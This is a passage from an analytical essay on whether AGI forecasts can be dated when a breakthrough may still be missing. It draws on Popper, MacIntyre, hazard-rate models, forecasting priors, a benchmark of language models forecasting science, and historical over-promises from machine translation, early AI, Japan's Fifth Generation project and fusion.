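Dividing the effort is a sensible hedge because it is useful whether or not scaling is sufficient, but it does not explain where "one or two" comes from. Nobody can count undiscovered ideas, and Hassabis admits in the same essay that no one knows for sure what will happen next. His number is probably a judgement about which weaknesses remain and how many of them a single new method could fix.

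Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for Hassabis's company, make a more detailed case. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe of pretraining, further tuning, longer thinking and tools will not reach human-level AGI. Current systems still lack memory far beyond today's context windows, continual learning, and reliable decision-making in interactive environments. Large research communities are already working on all of these with frontier-sized models, so Genewein and colleagues regard the likely solutions as developments of present methods. They consider a paradigm shift to be something more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, and think it is nearly impossible to predict.

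The case for expecting AGI in time depends heavily on whether AGI needs a paradigm shift or only evolutions of present methods. If evolutions are enough, forecasters can roughly estimate a date from current research. If AGI needs a paradigm shift, the DeepMind paper supports the critics' claim that nobody can give a date. Genewein and colleagues think present methods may well develop into AGI fairly smoothly, mostly by gaining components, but they cannot rule out that some faults, such as invented facts and poor handling of uncertainty, will require major changes, particularly if the cause is training on a dataset collected in advance. Their examples of possible paradigm shifts include explicit world models and pretraining based on reinforcement learning, which are close to what LeCun and Sutton want. The optimistic case therefore requires LeCun and Sutton to be wrong about how large a change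 AGI needs.

If scaling stalls, the search for alternatives could speed up. Genewein and colleagues expect laboratories to pursue paradigm shifts more intensely in that case, and AI has more researchers, money and computing than ever before. That makes a long pause less likely, but it does not guarantee a discovery by a particular year.

Most of the paper is about what happens after AGI. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The routes are further scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from November, presents these four again. They can proceed in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. Some of this applies before AGI too, because groups of weaker agents can already contribute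 to research. But the paper starts from AGI, so its four routes are not independent ways of reaching AGI.

The same authors also describe several obstacles. The one closest to the missing-breakthrough argument is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their colleague Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, which already contains concepts, such as force and causality, that people formed from raw experience over a very long time. A model might recombine these concepts brilliantly and still be unable to form new ones from raw data. The authors imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

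This thought experiment is less of a threat to the AGI forecasts than to the HLMI forecasts. A well-read person in 1650 could not have derived general relativity either, and the paper sets AGI at roughly the level of a median person. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might cap an individual system at about that level. HLMI, however, includes a theoretical physicist's work. New concepts also need testing against the physical world, and the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes limits how fast that testing can go.

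Another obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that developers could multiply capable AI researchers much faster than universities can train people. Effective compute combines physical computing with gains from better algorithms. If it grows about tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, and on a constant budget it would take nearly two years. The reply holds only if AI can already do the research well, and even very fast researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

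### Where the camps disagree

The critics do not all agree with one another, so their column gives the position that the missing-breakthrough argument needs.

| Point of dispute | Something essential is missing | Scaling is enough | New ideas will come in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone date a discovery? | No, so the forecast dates have no firm basis. | AGI needs no discovery, so growth in computing, data and money sets the date. | Roughly, if people are already working on the likely solutions. |
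| What will the record of forecasts show? | Promises of general ability keep coming due unmet. | Recent progress keeps beating expert forecasts. | Errors go both ways, so the range of dates should be wide. |
| How much progress came from new ideas? | The decisive steps did, and returns from scaling will flatten. | Little of it, compared with more computing and many small improvements. | A large share, and future progress will need both. |
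| Which abilities are missing? | At least one that stays weak however large models become. | None that larger models and longer training will not supply. | A few, such as continual learning and long-term memory, which new methods will supply. |
| Can AI do the inventing? | It will recombine known ideas without finding the missing one. | It will speed up progress, but AGI does not depend on it. | It will help people find the missing ideas sooner. |

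## Can anyone date a discovery that has not been made?

The missing-breakthrough argument works only if nobody can put useful odds on when an unmade discovery will arrive. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre gave reasons to think nobody can.

### Popper's preface and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, meaning theories such as Marxism that claim to know the laws of history and use them to predict its next stage. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which quotes the preface at length,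 uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He believed he had proved in a separate work, published in 1982 as *The Open Universe*, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

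MacIntyre took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and realises he has just invented it, so nobody will do so in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can rationally predict a discovery that consists of working out a radically new concept.

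Because the claim is limited to what is radically new, MacIntyre did not accept the flying machine as a counterexample, even though people wrote about it long before anyone built one. He replied that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. His claim also covers only predictions that rest on good reasons, so a novelist's lucky guess does not count against it.

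MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. Alonzo Church had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether the formula has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out conjectures that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every formula. MacIntyre's program would only have to identify some of the conjectures that will be proved, and it could give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

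### What the arguments leave open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. The premise is like a professor telling students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. This is a fair criticism of the logic, but it has limited force because the article also grants that people will almost certainly keep discovering things nobody anticipated.

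A more useful reply is that someone can predict that a discovery will occur without knowing its content. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. That prediction might have been badly wrong, but making it would not have required inventing anything. Forecasts of HLMI likewise describe the work that machines will do without specifying how they will do it. The abilities that critics call missing, such as a network that keeps learning for years without losing its old skills, can also be described without knowing how to build them.

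Neither philosopher ruled out this kind of prediction. Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and ruled out only those that depend on the growth of knowledge. The economic commentator Samuel Brittan overstated this when he wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", in a review quoted by its publisher, Routledge. MacIntyre allowed more than Popper. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study outline of the book, lists statistical regularities among the things he considered predictable in human life. One of his own examples was that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. If he is right, the chance of a solution depends on something people can measure, which is most of what a forecaster needs.

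However, his example concerns a well-defined problem. If AGI depends on something that nobody has noticed is missing, no one can specify it or count the people working on it. The philosophical argument still has force in that case, and it matches Genewein and colleagues' view that paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History takes his words from the next day's *Times*. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany that year, read about the speech in London. Soon afterwards, while waiting to cross Southampton Row, he saw how atoms might be made to yield power. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, each of those can set off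 another atom, and the reaction spreads without more energy from outside. BBC's *A Point of View* dates the idea to early October and If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* dates it to September, so it came a few weeks at most after Rutherford's speech.

Rutherford's remark was more sensible than it sounds. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, points out that he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator. As a source of power, such a beam would be about as efficient as running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN laboratory. He also knew how much energy the nucleus held, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. He was right about the method he was discussing, but it was a poor guide to what somebody else would think of that autumn. A critic who argues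 from the limits of today's AI to a late date for AGI takes the same risk.

The story also shows that a missing discovery can take years. The first idea came within weeks, but when Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, he knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and he spent years looking for one. In December 1938, five years after the first idea, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium splits, though they had not been looking for a source of power. It took another four years of engineering to get the first reactor running. Nobody in 1934 could have named the year of the first reactor, but it would have been wrong to conclude that it must be far away.

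The physicist Enrico Fermi put odds on a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had achieved one. He called it a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. The reaction worked, but one outcome is not enough to tell whether 10% was a bad estimate. People also retell this episode because it is dramatic. Estimating how long discoveries usually take requires counting the dull cases too, including those where nothing happened for decades.

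### A rate instead of a date

Nobody can say when a particular uranium atom will decay, but physicists know the chance that it will do so in any given year. Forecasters can treat a discovery in the same way. The hazard rate *h* is the chance per year that the discovery happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* stays constant, the chance of still waiting after *T* years is e^(−hT), so the chance that one breakthrough has arrived is

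P = 1 − e^(−hT)

AGI may need *k* breakthroughs instead of one. If researchers can work on all of them at once, and progress on one does not affect the others, the chance that all have arrived is

P = (1 − e^(−hT))^k

If each one has to wait for the one before, the total waiting time follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution, and

P = 1 − e^(−hT) · [1 + hT + (hT)²/2! + … + (hT)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

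The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than *k* breakthroughs have arrived by then.

If *h* = 0.05, the average wait for each breakthrough is 20 years. Counting from the end of 2026, there are 4 years to the end of 2030 and 24 to the end of 2050. For one breakthrough by 2050, *hT* is 1.2 and P is 1 − 0.30, or 70%. The value 0.05 is illustrative, so the table also gives results for half and double that rate.

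| Breakthroughs still needed | By 2030, *h* = 0.05 | By 2050, *h* = 0.025 | By 2050, *h* = 0.05 | By 2050, *h* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| Three, in parallel | 0.6% | 9% | 34% | 75% |
| Three, in sequence | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 43% |

These are the odds that all the necessary discoveries have been made. The odds of AGI itself are lower, because somebody still has to build the system. If building it takes five years after the last discovery, the 70% falls to 61%, and AGI by 2030 becomes impossible unless that discovery has already been made.

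Whether breakthroughs must come in sequence matters about as much as how many are needed. At *h* = 0.05, six breakthroughs in parallel have the same 12% chance by 2050 as three in sequence. This is also why the odds for Bouchard's six problems depended so heavily on the order. The odds also depend on whether the breakthroughs are independent. If a single idea would supply all three missing abilities, the chance by 2050 is 70%, not 34%. If two rival ideas would each be enough, their rates add, so two ideas at 0.05 count as one breakthrough at 0.10.

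The rate need not stay constant. If *h* starts at 0.05 and grows by 5% a year, because more people join the search or because AI speeds it up, the chance of one breakthrough by 2050 is about 90%. A funding collapse would lower the rate.

The formulas are useful even if nobody knows *h*, because people can average over its possible values. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The chance of one breakthrough by 2050 is then 21% in the first case and 88% in the second, which averages to 55%. Using the midpoint of *h* would instead give 70%, so uncertainty about the rate changes the forecast.

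The same goes for *k*, which affects early and late forecasts very differently. Someone might give equal weight to four possibilities: nothing is missing, one breakthrough is missing, three are missing in parallel, or three are missing in sequence. At *h* = 0.05, the chance that science is no longer the obstacle is then 30% by 2030 and 54% by 2050. Of that 30%, 25 percentage points come from the case where nothing is missing. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore mostly a bet that present methods are enough, while a forecast of AGI by 2050 could still be right if they are not.

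The formulas can also be run backwards to find the discovery rate that a forecast implies. The LEAP panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If one missing breakthrough were the only obstacle, that chance would correspond to a discovery rate of about 2% a year. With three missing breakthroughs, the rate for each would be 5% to 6% a year if researchers could work on all three at once, and 9% to 10% if each had to wait for the one before it. A critic who finds the forecast baseless could say which of these rates is too high, and why.

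### Where a rate could come from

The comparison with uranium fails here. Physicists know uranium's decay rate because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms, but forecasters have no such set of identical breakthroughs to observe. They have tried three substitutes for this kind of data.

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next *T* trials is T/(n + T + 1). Researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If they have not succeeded by the end of 2026, and each year counts as one trial, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of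 AGI in the following 24 years, by the end of 2050, is then 24/95, or about 25%.

The rule's weakness is that it uses almost no information. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends heavily on the chosen start date. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when deep neural networks took over image recognition, would count only 14 years of failure and get a 62% chance by 2050. The rule works a little better for a specific problem with a known starting point. For example, researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and after 37 years without a generally accepted solution, the rule gives a 39% chance of one by 2050.

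Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, corrects the worst of these faults. Davidson asks what odds of AGI would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that it has not yet succeeded. He replaces the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability" *p*, based on how often other ambitious research efforts have succeeded. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/p + n). His central value for *p* is 1/300 a year.

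Extending this to the end of 2026 gives about 6% by 2050, compared with Laplace's 25%. With *p* at 1/100 the answer is 12%, and at 1/1,000 it is 2%. Davidson also ran versions in which a trial is a given increase in research effort or computing instead of a calendar year. These gave higher answers because both inputs were growing quickly. His overall central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

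The result of Davidson's method therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and so on the choice of comparison cases. Seventy years of failure only lower the estimate from 1/300 to 1/370. The name includes "semi" because the person in isolation never finds out what the systems can do. Someone who has seen AI solve the Navier–Stokes problem knows a great deal that this method deliberately leaves out, so the method is a starting point for a forecast that should also take such evidence into account.

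The third substitute is a record of actual discoveries. AI Impacts looked at how long well-known mathematical conjectures had stayed open and found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. This supports the constant hazard rate, at least for mathematics, because the curve has that shape only if a conjecture's chance of being resolved in the next year depends little on its age. The implied rate is about 0.006 a year, which gives a 13% chance by 2050.

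But conjectures become famous partly because they stay unsolved for a long time, so a list of famous ones leaves out many that were solved quickly. Many of the famous ones also had only a handful of people working on them at any one time, whereas companies now spend billions on AI. A conjecture has one precise statement, while the problem of building AGI may have many acceptable solutions. The mathematical record is also becoming outdated, since most of it comes from a time when only people were looking for proofs. Each of these differences suggests that 0.006 is too low for AI, but we can't tell from them by how much.

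### Asking AI systems to forecast discoveries

Instead of deriving a rate, one could ask a well-informed forecaster. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast scientific advances. The researchers turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly from leading journals and widely read AI papers, into over 17,000 questions. Six models had to predict whether an advance would happen, which method would produce it and when it would appear, and to describe how they would achieve it themselves. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

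The models did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Their accuracy ranged from about 45% to 53%, and always answering no would have scored 57%. They did much better at picking the right method out of four, where GPT-5.4 reached 79%. The multiple-choice format explains most of why they seemed able to predict the content of a discovery but not its occurrence, the reverse of what Popper and MacIntyre would lead one to expect. It gave the models the right answer already put into words. When they had to propose a method themselves, even the best model scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked.

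The yes-or-no questions are also far narrower than a question about AGI. One was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain class of opioid-like drugs strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, but the correct answer was yes. When asked separately for a date, it gave November 2029, almost four years late. A question this detailed describes much of the discovery, so a wrong answer is little evidence of whether a model could estimate the rate of progress in pain research.

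All six models tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors between 4 and 26 months. The design of the test biases the results in that direction, because it includes only advances published by March 2026. A sensible forecaster who thought an advance might come in 2025 or 2035 would look late on average, because the advances that will come in 2035 are not in the sample. The late dates therefore do not by themselves show that forecasters underestimate how fast science moves. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average publication date beat every model by a wide margin, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

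One of the questions avoids this problem because its answer did not exist yet. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. This was a real forecast, though it is a single case and a short extrapolation.

People were right 73% of the time about whether something would happen, across 100 AI-related advances. GPT-4o, the only model they were compared with, was right 52.5% of the time with the same background material. The participants had to skip any result they recognised, though some may have half-remembered a few. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and all six models in the test came before GPT-6 Astra. If the human score holds up, discoveries in AI are partly foreseeable a year or two ahead, which matters for the missing-breakthrough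 argument. That may not extend to 2050, since Wu and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to long-term research trajectories.

Two related projects suggest that some of this skill can be taught. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results roughly matched or outperformed the leading models at judging which of two research ideas would work better. Its data come from language-processing research, where leaderboards give a clear winner. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a new paper's central insight from the earlier papers it had built on. They used 17,000 examples from eight fields and trained a small model to get closer to the real insight.

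In MacIntyre's terms, most of these insights are probably additive, like the flying machine, because they combine existing ideas. The task also supplies the right ideas to combine, which only someone with hindsight could select. If the missing step towards AGI is additive too, its content may be more predictable than the philosophers allowed. Nobody has shown anything similar for a radically new concept, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for it.

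### Evidence that would fix *h* and *k*

The best evidence for *h* would be a list of open AI problems written down in advance, with a clear test for each and the date each was solved. The list would have to keep the problems that nobody solved, or it would repeat the bias in the conjecture data. The estimate of *h* would then be the number of solutions divided by the total years the problems spent open. Five solutions in 100 problem-years, for example, would give *h* = 0.05. But with only five solutions, the usual 95% range for *h* runs from about 0.016 to 0.117, and the chance of one breakthrough by 2050 from 32% to 94%. Narrowing these ranges much would take dozens of solved problems that resemble the missing breakthrough, and AI research has probably not produced that many yet.

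Evidence about *k* is easier to get. Developers can train a series of increasingly large models with the same method and measure how each weakness changes. A weakness that shrinks steadily does not need a breakthrough, but one that persists as the models grow may need one. Developers can also check whether fixing one weakness reduces the others, which would mean that the critics have been counting a single gap several times.

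LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Chollet each described a different gap. If each gap needs its own breakthrough and researchers can work on all four at once, the chance of having them all by 2050 is 24% at *h* = 0.05. If GPT-6 Astra has already closed the gaps that Marcus and Chollet described, two are left and the chance rises to 49%. Both figures assume that the list is complete. A critic could test this by publishing a full list now and checking, as the gaps are closed, whether machines reach the forecast capability or new gaps have to be added.

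## Five promises that ran ahead of the technology

Past public promises about technology that were specific enough to check are a rough substitute for a dated list of open problems. People remember the five cases below because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. But we can ask whether each one lacked a scientific idea, money and engineering, or people who wanted to use the result.

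### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, stems and endings. It translated about 60 sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

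The rules chose between meanings and rearranged words. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. The program checked the ending and printed "angle" for *-a* and "coal" for *-ya*. Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, changing the Russian order "general major" to "major general".

The press quoted Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown University, as forecasting that translation in important areas of several languages might be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three, years hence", which meant 1957 to 1959. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that he thought scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. But IBM's announcement, quoted in CIO's *Computerized language translation started 58 years ago*, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

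The method could not grow as Dostert hoped. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and the rules looked only at neighbouring items. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The sentences outside chemistry, which impressed the journalists most, relied on dictionary codes that the team had written especially for the occasion. When Georgetown finally received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

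After ten years and $20 million of government money, ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed machine translation in *Language and Machines* (1966). The report printed four systems' recent translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system rendered the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. Another rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a test with physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output by hand made it usable, but the corrected translations cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for an outside translator.

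ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that the task required basic knowledge nobody had, and that it was "anybody's guess how soon" anyone would get it. This is almost exactly the missing-breakthrough argument, and it was correct in 1966. Hutchins objects that the committee unfairly compared later systems with the 1954 showcase, whose makers had chosen the sentences. That objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the reading tests or the costs.

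The solution came from a different direction. In the late 1980s a group at IBM that had worked on speech recognition stopped writing rules and collected translations instead, mainly the records of the Canadian parliament in English and French. For a foreign sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) · P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is how likely *e* is as English, and the second is how likely *f* is as a translation of it. The program estimated both by counting, so nobody had to write a rule for choosing between "cells" and "cages." "Cells of different tissues" scores higher because English texts contain such phrases and hardly ever mention cages of different fabrics. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006 and began replacing the method with neural networks in 2016. Those networks use the whole sentence, so a distant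 word can settle the meaning of an ambiguous one.

Useful machine translation of general text came 47 to 49 years after Dostert's deadline, or nearly 60 if only the neural systems count. The gap was scientific, though less purely so than it appeared in 1966. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach in 1949, five years before the New York demonstration. Making it work took several further ideas, as well as computers and collections of translated text that did not exist in his lifetime. Yngve had expected the missing knowledge to be about how a machine could understand language, but the IBM group made considerable progress with very little of that knowledge.

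### Simon, Newell and the combinatorial explosion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had better grounds for optimism than Dostert. By 1957 they had written, with J. C. Shaw, a program that proved theorems in logic. In a lecture published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the four predictions in full.

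The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The date for mathematics depends on what counts as important. In 1996, 29 years after Simon's deadline, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for some 60 years. By a stricter standard, the prediction might not have come true until September 2026, 59 years late, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon mentioned in the same lecture that a "competent judge" already found one computer's compositions interesting. Psychologists mostly chose not to do what the last prediction said they would.

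Simon went further in the 1960s, predicting that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the statement to his 1965 book on automation, although other accounts date it differently. He was describing something close to what the 2023 survey called high-level machine intelligence. Counting from 1965, it was due by 1985, and 41 years after that deadline it has still not arrived.

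By 1972 the British Science Research Council had so many applications for AI funding that it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He singled out one general cause, the failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion".

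To see what he meant, suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every sequence of moves, with ten moves available at each step. A puzzle that takes ten steps has 10¹⁰ sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second gets through them in under three hours. A puzzle with fifteen steps has 10¹⁵, and the same computer needs 32 years. A machine a thousand times faster can search only thirteen steps in the original three hours, instead of ten. Programs that worked well on toy problems therefore failed on slightly larger ones, even with faster hardware.

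A program can avoid this by searching less. If it can pick out the two of the ten moves worth trying at each step, fifteen steps produce only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences, which it can check in a fraction of a second. Researchers called such guidance a heuristic. Lighthill replied that the guidance came from people, who had to put a lot of detailed knowledge about each subject into the program. A chess heuristic was useless for chemistry, so he argued that heuristics brought general intelligence no nearer.

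John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Discussing the failed predictions in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he admitted that every so often someone invents a general scheme and believes that any problem will fit into it once a person has supplied the facts. Simon and Newell extrapolated their forecast from one such scheme, the General Problem Solver, which turned out not to be general. If they had been right about it, their dates might have been right too.

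McCarthy misjudged at least part of what was missing. He thought master-level chess would probably require programs that could recognise patterns of play as people do, and he did not see how to predict when such programs would arrive. Programs reached master level in the 1980s, largely through faster search on special hardware, and Deep Blue later examined about 200 million positions a second. For Go, which has far more moves to consider, he thought a successful program would certainly have to divide a problem into subproblems and combine the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 without an explicit procedure for doing that, having learned from games which moves deserved attention. AlphaGo also answered Lighthill's objection, since people no longer had to write the heuristic themselves.

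Lighthill was also a poor forecaster. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but in the 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. His report led British funders and universities to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Lighthill had complained that programs needed detailed human knowledge. During the 1970s researchers embraced this need by interviewing experts and writing down what they knew. An expert system holds a large set of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and a program that chains them. Given the rules "if a patient has X, suspect Y" and "if Y is suspected, order test Z", it will order test Z for a patient with X. Such systems could be very useful. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to work out which parts and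 cables each customer's computer required.

Japan's government decided to build a whole generation of computers around this approach. The plan in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) called for prototypes by 1990, and it was admirably specific about what they should do:

- **Translation:** a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators.
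- **Speech:** understanding questions that draw on about 10,000 words, and holding a natural conversation.
- **Go:** the standard of an amateur of the first grade.
- **Knowledge:** storing and retrieving 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data.
- **Speed:** 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed 10,000 to 100,000.

The Fifth Generation Computer Project ran from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That was much less money than the publicity suggested, since the Los Angeles Times (1989) had described the project as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the Moon landing.

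The hardware work went fairly well. The engineers built five models of a parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German researcher Wolfgang Bibel praised the enormous gains from parallel computing and the use of logic as a single framework for machines and software. But none of this produced a computer that could converse or translate as planned. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give its software away to anyone who wanted it, in a story Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The Times also reported that the computer industry had moved in another direction since 1982. Even a technically successful machine might therefore have found few buyers.

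Faster inference could not help because the machines lacked knowledge. A computer working from incomplete rules reaches the same wrong answers however fast it runs. Hand-written rules are nearly always incomplete. "Birds fly" needs exceptions for penguins, chicks, dead birds and birds with broken wings. People handle these cases without ever having listed them, so an expert can't dictate them to an engineer.

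Rules also interfere with one another. A set of 20,000 rules contains about 200 million pairs, and a new rule may conflict with any of the old ones. The engineers who maintained XCON reported in 1987 that it had 6,200 rules and that about half changed every year. Those rules covered only one company's products, for which the possible parts were known.

An American project called Cyc tested whether 20,000 rules were simply too few, which would make the gap a matter of engineering. Its staff began writing down common sense by hand in 1984 and had entered more than 20 million statements after three decades. Cyc had some specialised uses, but it did not become the machine its founder had hoped for, one that could learn the rest by reading. This is good evidence that the gap was scientific.

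Learning from data closed the gap, as it had for translation. By 1997, commercial programs that used statistics from recorded speech could take dictation with a large general vocabulary. Go programs reached the planned amateur grade around 2008, after researchers found a search method that judges a position by playing out many random games from it. Open-ended conversation became possible only with large language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 32 years after the prototypes were due. The Fifth Generation planners had therefore chosen achievable goals, but their method would not have reached them however much money was spent.

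### Fusion power

Fusion power is the most popular comparison for people who doubt AI forecasts, because forecasters have been saying since the 1950s that it is a few decades away. Heavy forms of hydrogen, usually deuterium and tritium, release energy when their nuclei join. This requires temperatures above 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control this release of energy within two decades.

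The early optimism about fusion rested on a mistake about plasma. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, and they withdrew the announcement within months. The particles they had detected came from instabilities in the plasma, not from its overall heat. The gap at that stage was clearly scientific, because physicists had to learn how such instabilities work before they could hold a hot plasma for long.

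In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a fusion plan that gave a different date for each level of spending. With maximum effort, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. Smaller budgets moved the date to 1993, 1998 and 2005. The plan gave no date for the lowest level, which kept spending roughly flat, and people later called that scenario "fusion never". US spending rose for a few years, fell during the 1980s and then stayed below even the lowest level for decades.

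Supporters of fusion conclude that nobody broke a promise, because nobody paid for it. A forecast conditional on funding isn't wrong when the funding never comes, but it isn't confirmed either, and later events suggest that the dates were too early even for the full budget. In 1982 German researchers discovered by accident a way of running a reactor that roughly doubled how long the plasma held its heat, and today's designs rely on it. In 1986 physicists working on something else discovered materials that stay superconducting at much higher temperatures, which no planner in 1976 could have budgeted for. These materials make stronger magnets possible, and for a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, has a field of 5.3 tesla at the centre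 of its plasma. SPARC, a much smaller American reactor that uses the newer magnets, is designed for 12.2 tesla, which at the same pressure ratio would give about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre.

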